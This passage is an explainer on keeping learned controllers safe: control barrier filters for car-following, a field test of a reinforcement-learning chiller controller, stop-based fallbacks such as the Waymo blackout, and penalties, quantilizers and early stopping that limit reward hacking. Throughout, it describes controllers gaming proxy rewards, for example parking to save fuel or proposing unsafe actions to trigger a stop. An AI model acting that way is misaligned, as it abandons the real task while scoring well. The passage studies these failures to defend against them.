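| 60 m | 30 m/s | 6 | 1.67 m/s² | 1 m/s², as proposed |
| 60 m | 25 m/s | 6 | −1.11 m/s² | Brake at 1.11 m/s² |
| 54 m | 25 m/s | 0 | −2.78 m/s² | Brake at 2.78 m/s² |
| 54 m | 20 m/s | 0 | −5.56 m/s² | Brake at 5.56 m/s² |

The correction grows smoothly as the situation gets worse, whereas a threshold rule would switch from no braking to full braking. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) used this type of filter for car-following with automated trucks.

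This barrier does nothing to keep the car moving. A stationary car has v = 0, so B equals the gap and stays positive however far the leader drives away. To prevent the car from dropping back, the designer can add a second barrier with an upper limit on the gap, for example 60 metres plus three seconds of travel:

B₂ = 60 + 3v − D

The same steps now give a smallest acceleration allowed:

a ≥ (v_lead − v − α(60 + 3v − D)) / 3

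If the leader drives at 10 metres per second and the car is stationary, this condition starts to force the car forward when the gap reaches 40 metres. If the car were still at rest at a gap of 46 metres, it would have to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared or more.

### Live cooling in two commercial facilities

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learned controller on real chiller plants, which produce the cold water that cools the air in large buildings. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, to run the plants at two facilities. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

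Every five minutes, the controller received a reward equal to minus the energy the plant had used. The reward did not include comfort, so switching the chillers off would have maximised it. Trane and the facility managers therefore helped define 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings such as water temperature. The team had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for breaking these limits.

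The controller chose its settings as follows:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the action constraints.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded any combination that came too close to a limit, given how much the ten networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for disagreement. About 5 percent of the time it tried a promising but uncertain one, to learn from the result.
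5. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the action before it reached the equipment.

In step 3, the controller added one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average, so it kept further from a limit when its predictions were less certain. Suppose the water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and the average prediction is 7.0 °C. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.1 °C, because the sum is 7.1 °C, but fails if it is 0.4 °C, because the sum is 7.4 °C.

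The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers ran, because a chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours and the networks could not predict that far ahead. The rules also prevented the learned controller from saving energy by shutting down all the chillers.

The plant's existing rule-based controller took over again in three situations:

- The learned controller had broken a constraint by more than the tolerated amount.
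- It had produced no action, because of a software fault or because no combination satisfied every constraint.
- The research team or the building management provider had switched it off.

After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch the learned controller back on by hand. Some of the cases with no valid action exposed constraints that contradicted one another, and the team worked with Trane to correct them.

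Each test lasted three months. The learned controller and the existing one ran the plant on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Both controllers sometimes broke sensor limits, about equally often.

At least part of the saving came from running the plant more efficiently. For example, the learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder, which reduced the chillers' power use and the plant's total. Trane had tuned the existing controller before the tests, so savings over an untuned plant might be larger. However, the tests took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads. Luo and colleagues did not have time to test the protective measures separately,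 so the results do not show which were necessary.

### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical guarantees behind shields and barriers hold only if the sensors, the model and the actuators behave as the designer assumed.

In one case from the cooling tests, a sensor inside a chiller read about 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the shared water pipe, where the 7.2 °C limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which produced a reading of 7.2 °C in the pipe. Luo and colleagues describe this as a useful correction for miscalibration, which is right if the pipe sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was really at 8.3 °C and the controller was breaking the limit, but the data would not show it. An override that reads the same faulty sensor cannot detect the problem.

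An override that relies on a model is subject to the model's errors. Oh and colleagues compared two overrides on simulated driving tasks. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. It had no violations in training in five runs on each of the two tasks. However, the simulator predicted the car's motion exactly, which no model of a real car can do.

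Actuator limits can make the required correction impossible. In the last row of the car-following table, the car has to brake at 5.56 metres per second squared. If its brakes can reach only 3, no available action satisfies the barrier condition. With those brakes, the 1.8-second gap is too short for an emergency. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 54 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the leader stops after 56 metres. The follower therefore has 110 metres in which to stop but needs 150.

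The designer can require a larger gap or a smaller α, so that braking starts earlier. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) simulated a car behind a braking leader and found that whether a valid action existed depended heavily on such parameters. Adjusting them while the car drove ensured that a valid action always existed in the simulation.

### How a policy comes to depend on its override

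If an override corrects every dangerous action during training, the policy may never learn to avoid proposing one. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They trained policies with a barrier filter, a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, both, or neither. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

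| Training method | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse than one trained with neither. This is probably because, during training, the filter replaced proposals to drive into an obstacle with safe movements, and the policy was still rewarded for progress. Adding a penalty for unsafe proposals and for the size of the correction removed most of this dependence on the filter. Even so, the failure rate of the policy trained with both rose from 1 to 7.3 percent without the filter, which is a good reason to keep the filter if the machine can run it.

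Yang and colleagues removed the filter on their real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, because noisy position estimates make such filters hard to use on hardware. In demonstrations, the robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, while a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled on them.

Dependence matters less if the override is always present. Oh and colleagues prove that using the same perfect filter in training and operation does not reduce long-run reward compared with the best policy that never breaks the safety rules. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest possible safe region. The proof also assumes that the system starts in that region and that its dynamics do not change. Using the same filter at both stages matters, according to *Turning Safety into Competence*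 (2026), because the policy then experiences the results of interventions and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a study of a drifting car, likewise reports that the filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later.

Adding the override only after training can cause a different problem. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which policies trained without a filter kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept correcting them, so the machine oscillated between the proposed and corrected actions.

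Some designs rely on the override deliberately. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy decides how long to wait before its next control command, and with an override in place it could safely wait longer. Across the tasks, a policy trained without the override needed between 1.27 and 1.84 times as many commands. In one variant with a fixed waiting time, the override acted on 80.6 percent of steps in a pendulum task, so it was doing most of the controlling. Designers should record this percentage, because good overall performance can hide heavy reliance on the override.

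A learned override also needs experience of dangerous situations. The Interstate 24 network lost its ability to handle large gaps once they became rare in training. *FAITH* (2026) guards against this kind of forgetting by continuing to train its safety filter on old unsafe and near-unsafe experiences.

The proof by Oh and colleagues is about the best safe policy under the given reward, so a perfect filter will preserve that policy even if it is to stand still.

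The reward must count the energy of the action the machine carries out. If it counted the energy of the proposed action instead, a cooling controller could always propose "off" and earn a perfect score while the override cooled the building. Oh et al. avoid this by calculating the reward from the filtered action.

### When the fallback is to stop

An override needs something safe to switch to. The chiller plants had an existing controller that went on cooling the buildings. Vehicles usually stop. That worked for the simulated car in the experiments by Oh and colleagues because the walls and pillars around it did not move, but a car that stops on a road may be hit by other vehicles.

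Regulators call the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The British standards body BSI adds in *Minimal risk condition* that the right form depends on the setting and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt immediately. The two simplest manoeuvres in the ISO (2024) standard are stopping in a straight line and stopping in the lane, and either can leave the vehicle in the path of traffic.

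Automated vehicles can add to congestion when many stop at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and put out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sharp rise in requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while waiting for a response.

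Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, partly to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. According to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025), service resumed on Sunday evening.

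This was designed fallback behaviour, not learned gaming. Waymo added the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waiting briefly for confirmation may be sensible for one car, but the power cut caused many cars to request it at the same time. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

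In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that SAE J3016, a widely used standard for driving automation, should include a minimum level of safety in its definition of a minimal risk condition. Otherwise, a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not might still qualify. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on draft United Nations rules for automated driving, notes that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its fallback condition in an unsafe place. The UN forum adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

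Stopping the machine is a particularly awkward fallback for a controller trained to save energy, because it minimises energy use without doing the task. If an override stops the machine whenever the policy outputs an unsafe action, and the reward counts only energy, the policy could learn to output unsafe actions to trigger the stop. A designer can remove this incentive by treating each stop as a failed episode with a large enough penalty, or by using a fallback that keeps providing the service, as the chiller plants did.

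## Limiting how far the controller optimises

A fuel reward that works for ordinary driving can fail for unusual driving. Among people who drive the same road at the same speed, those who burn less fuel usually brake less and disturb the traffic less. A car parked in the lane burns even less fuel, but it blocks the road. A designer who cannot repair the reward can instead limit how far training moves the controller from the behaviour for which the reward works.

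### Four kinds of limit

Suppose an ordinary 50-second drive burns 80 millilitres of fuel, a smooth one burns 70, and standing still for the same time burns 15. The reward is the negative of the fuel burned. The invented figures below show how three of the limits affect a car that can stop.

| Behaviour | Score | Score if capped at −70 | Meets a 70 ml target | Share of human drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
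| Stand still | −15 | −70 | Yes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Drive smoothly | −70 | −70 | Yes | 1 in 10 |
| Drive as usual | −80 | −80 | No | Most |

A limit on actions, which the table leaves out, restricts what the controller may command. In the 2022 field test on Interstate 24, software kept the speed setting at 20 miles an hour or more, so the network could not stop the car. A limit on acceleration alone would not have been enough, because a car can brake gently to a standstill. The designer therefore has to know in advance that low speed is the danger, and even then the car may settle at the lowest speed allowed.

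With a cap on the reward value, savings beyond a certain point do not raise the reward. With a cap at −70, standing still ties with smooth driving instead of beating it, and both beat ordinary driving. The cap is more useful when the reward also includes the task, because even a tiny reward for distance then breaks the tie in favour of smooth driving. Without the cap, the distance reward would have to be worth more than 55 millilitres of fuel for smooth driving to win.

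*Satisficing* means accepting any behaviour that reaches a set target instead of looking for the best one. Smooth driving and standing still both meet a target of 70 millilitres of fuel, so the result depends on which one the search finds first. A search that starts from human driving will probably find smooth driving, while one that starts from random behaviour may find standing still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) discusses the objection that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice. For example, a car that burns as little fuel as possible also meets the target.

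The remaining option is to limit how far the controller departs from a *base policy*, a known and acceptable way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. Human drivers rarely stand still, so a controller that often does is far from the base policy. The designer only has to supply a base policy that seldom stops, and does not have to foresee this failure. Ordinary training has no such limit, so thousands of small updates can gradually produce a controller that keeps the car parked.

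### Reward hacking measured against a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy to define reward hacking. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, trained on such a proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

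The definition by Skalse and colleagues compares every possible pair of policies, which makes almost any proxy hackable. Under the definition used here, a policy that improves only slightly on human driving is disappointing but has not hacked the reward. This definition also excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward, which would make a car drive terribly but would be obviously wrong from the start.

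Fuel use per second may fail the correlation test. People burn less fuel per second in slow traffic, when they also make the least progress. Over a day of mixed traffic, a reward equal to negative fuel use per second could therefore correlate negatively with a true reward that values progress. A designer could discover this from recorded drives before training. The correlation is more likely to be positive if the designer compares fuel use at similar traffic speeds or measures it per kilometre.

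### How much departure the proxy can justify

For a correlated proxy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

ΔJ_true / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (ΔJ_proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each ΔJ is the new policy's average reward per step minus the base policy's, with later steps counting for less. Each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

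χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Here μ(s, a) is the share of time the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ_base(s, a) is the same share for the base policy. The result applies only if the new policy stays in situations that the base policy sometimes visits.

The proof puts both rewards on a common scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has a variance of 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

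Suppose human drivers are stationary 1 percent of the time and r is 0.8. The table divides all situations into "moving" and "stopped" and shows the proxy gain, in standard deviations, that a policy needs before the formula guarantees any true improvement. It also shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a more common measure of how much two distributions differ.

| Time stopped under the new policy | χ² | KL | Proxy gain needed |
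|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 24 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 99 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

In the earlier example, an ordinary drive burns 1.6 millilitres a second and a parked car burns 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.5, parking improves the proxy by 2.6 standard deviations, well below the 6.0 needed.

To use the result in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy:

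maximise J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

Under this objective, the parked car scores worse than human driving because its penalty exceeds its fuel saving. A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward needs a smaller penalty. If the true reward is unknown, so is the correlation r, and the designer has to estimate r or try several values of λ.

Chi-squared penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL does. If human drivers were stationary 0.01 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the χ² of a permanently parked car would rise from 99 to 9,999, while its KL divergence would only double, from 4.6 to 9.2.

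### Why the penalty counts visits and not only actions

It is easier to compare the probabilities that two policies assign to each action, and chatbot developers commonly do this. This works for chatbots because training usually treats a whole reply as one action. But a physical controller makes many decisions in a row, so small differences in these probabilities can add up.

Suppose a human-like car has a 0.1 percent chance each second of pulling over and parking for the rest of a five-minute episode, and a learned policy has a 1 percent chance. In any one second, the two policies almost always do the same thing. By the end of the episode, 26 percent of the human-like cars have parked, compared with 95 percent of the learned ones. A penalty on action probabilities measures the small difference at each step, while one on state visits takes into account that the learned car spends most of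 its time parked.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with diabetes. A policy that was slightly more likely than the base policy to give less insulin had similar action probabilities, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee that a policy with a higher penalised score has a higher true reward.

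How often a policy visits each situation is harder to measure, so the researchers trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output gave an estimate of the ratio μ/μ_base, which they used to lower the reward for situations that the new policy visited unusually often compared with the base policy. Training alternated between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

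### Results in simulated traffic and glucose control

The traffic test used the highway on-ramp where cars rewarded for mean speed had learned to park. Its base policy was a standard model of human driving. In the glucose test, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin and the true reward measured the patient's health. The earlier study by Pan and colleagues had these two rewards the other way round. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

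| Policy | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

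In both tasks, the χ² penalty on visits improved on the base policy by about 85 percent as much as training on the true reward did. In traffic, all four penalties prevented the collapse, with modest differences between them. In glucose control, the penalties on action probabilities left the patient no better off than the base policy did. The traffic result depended on counting actions as well as states, since a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18.

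Each figure comes from the penalty weight that worked best for that method. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the weight this way and might get worse results. However, visit-based penalties also worked well over a wider range of weights than action-based ones.

### Sampling from the best human drives

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit that needs no correlation. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by the proxy, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions in the base distribution. For a controller, an "action" can be a whole drive or a whole policy.

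Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property behind its guarantee. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the base distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

because discarding everything outside the best fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely. Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which the proxy leaves out and which is never negative. Then

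expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a) / q

The sum on the right, before dividing by q, is the expected cost of the base distribution. A quantilizer that samples from the best tenth therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of imitation, and one that samples from the best hundredth has at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer does not know what the cost is.

Suppose a designer has recorded 1,000 human drives, and in one of them the car stood still in its lane the whole time. That drive used 15 millilitres of fuel and had a hidden cost of 1,000 points, while the others had no hidden cost. Of the other 999 drives, the 99 that used the least fuel averaged 70 millilitres, and the nine that used the least averaged 65.

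| Fraction kept | Drives kept | Chance of picking the stopped car | Average fuel | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% | 80 ml | 1 |
| Best 10% | 100 | 1% | 69 ml | 10 |
| Best 1% | 10 | 10% | 60 ml | 100 |
| Best 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 15 ml | 1,000 |

The expected cost reaches its limit in every row because the harmful drive has the best fuel score. If a millilitre of fuel is worth one point, keeping the best 10 percent gives the lowest total of the four rows, slightly below plain imitation. Keeping the best 1 percent already gives a much higher total than imitation.

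If the car quantilized its decision every second instead of sampling a whole drive, the factor of 1/q could multiply with each decision. With q = 0.1, the limit after 50 decisions could be 10^50, which is too large to be useful. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

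The guarantee also fails if the proxy can omit large benefits as well as harms. Pulling over for an ambulance uses extra fuel, so a drive that includes it ranks low, and the quantilizer may discard the drives that mattered most. Carey proves that if the omitted benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no performance guarantee, while plain imitation still has one.

Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three simulated tasks, using recorded human play:

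- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley. The proxy rewarded being far to the right, and an ordinary learner stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards. The proxy rewarded forward lean, and the learner leaned forward and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

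Quantilizers outperformed the ordinary learners on the true objective in all three tasks, but they rarely outperformed simple imitation. In Hopper, keeping the best 1 percent of human attempts clearly beat imitation, while keeping larger fractions made little difference. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, possibly because the networks only approximated the selected attempts, an error the mathematical guarantee does not cover.

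### Stopping training early

If the true reward rises during training and later falls, a designer can try to stop at the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small simulated problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They paired true rewards with imperfect proxies and found that, as they increased the pressure to optimise the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They generated the rewards at random, so this is not an estimate of how often rewards written by engineers fail.

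Their stopping rule treats each reward as an arrow in a space whose coordinates are the visit frequencies. The angle between two arrows is zero if the rewards rank all policies in the same order. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when

gain in proxy return / change in visit frequencies < sin(θ) × length of the proxy arrow

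At first the policy can move directly in the direction that increases the proxy reward, which also raises every reward within a sufficiently small angle of the proxy. Later it reaches limits, because it cannot spend more than all of its time in one place, and has to move along them instead. The proxy then rises more slowly for the same change in behaviour, and some rewards within the angle θ begin to fall. With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below half of its highest possible rate.

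The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates θ, the protection can disappear.

Early stopping helps an energy-minimising controller only if it learns good behaviour before it reaches the degenerate optimum. The robot that Fu and colleagues trained stood still at first and walked later, so stopping training too early would have left it standing still.

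### Screening what the controller learns from

Modification-Considering Value Learning limits which experiences a controller may learn from, without keeping it near a base policy. Opryshko and colleagues first train a model of the reward on data that contains no gaming. When a new experience brings a reward that the model did not predict, the program does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it.
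2. It runs both resulting policies and scores them with the current reward model and the current estimate of later rewards.
3. It keeps the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

The team tested this on the simulated four-legged robot with the planted bonus for hard ground contact, and on two other simulated machines. A robot arm could earn 50 extra points by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 steps, and a two-legged runner earned a bonus for running with its front close to the ground. Data from random movements was enough to train the first reward model for each machine.

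| Machine | Ordinary training | With screening | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 75 min | 135 min | 1.8 times |
| Four-legged robot | 68 min | 206 min | 3.0 times |
| Two-legged runner | 65 min | 272 min | 4.2 times |

Screening brought all three close to the results of training on the true reward, but so did the simpler method of freezing the first reward model and training on its predictions. Screening had a clear advantage in one of the team's gridworlds, where the frozen model was inaccurate. In one training run on the four-legged robot, the controller also exploited errors in the frozen model, and its true performance collapsed.

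This method would probably not prevent a car from stopping to save fuel. The reward for low fuel use at rest is correct and predictable, so it would not prompt a check, and the score in step 2 would favour stopping anyway. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness for a reward like the one in CoastRunners, where the boat circled for points. The method works better against unexpected bonuses, such as those from a failing sensor, than against a reward that leaves out the task.

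### What has run on hardware

Controllers with limits on their actions have run on real machines, including the cars on Interstate 24. Controllers trained with energy rewards that have a maximum value have also run on real machines. Liang and colleagues used such a reward on a four-legged robot, but it keeps rising as the robot uses less energy, so the controller still has an incentive to save more.

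The results for visit-based penalties, quantilizers, early stopping and Modification-Considering Value Learning come from simulation. On a real machine, a visit-based penalty would need enough recorded behaviour to estimate how often the base policy reaches each situation. Highway drivers provide such records, but a new type of robot may have no acceptable behaviour to record.

### The cost of staying close to familiar behaviour

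A guarantee relative to a base policy is only as good as that policy. Human drivers amplify traffic waves, so a controller that is no worse than they are may still create them. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their method gives a near-optimal policy if the base policy was already near-optimal, but there is least to gain in that case.

The limit can also exclude the improvement the designer wants. The Interstate 24 cars smoothed traffic by leaving larger gaps than people do. If no driver in the records ever left a 100-metre gap in dense traffic, the guarantee cannot cover a policy that does. Even among familiar situations, the formula can fail to guarantee any improvement when another policy is better on both the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a problem for every r between 0 and 1.

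Opryshko and colleagues tested this objection in four gridworlds. They looked for a penalty weight that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a cautious reference policy and a policy that gamed the reward. In one gridworld, they found no such weight in any of ten runs. In the other three, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all, depending on the task and on how they constructed the policies.

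The two groups' results differ on a task where a robot waters tomatoes and can earn false reward by making them all appear watered. Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable weight in at most 30 percent of runs. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy with the χ² penalty on their own version of the task, and it scored 9.17, against 5.86 for the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues compared only three fixed policies, so training with the penalty might still find a good policy outside those three. The groups also used different base policies, and whether the method works may depend on that choice.

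A designer can allow more change by checking each new policy before using it as the next base. Without those checks, the increases allowed in each round multiply, so three rounds of quantilizing with q = 0.1 could raise the expected harm a thousandfold.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for a quantilizer. Suppose one human drive in a million involves a fuel-saving manoeuvre, such as switching off the engine at speed, that causes a pile-up. A quantilizer that keeps the best 1 percent of drives could make such a drive 100 times as likely, or one in 10,000. A fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day would then cause a pile-up every day on average, instead of one every 100 days.

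A record of 1,000 drives would almost certainly not contain this manoeuvre, so a quantilizer that replays recorded drives could not choose it, but one that samples from a model fitted to those drives might. The missing pile-ups would also mislead a designer who used the record to estimate the correlation r. Fuel use could appear to track the true reward closely, although a single pile-up in the data would lower the correlation sharply. For behaviour this dangerous, an explicit constraint or an override is safer than a limit that only makes it unlikely.
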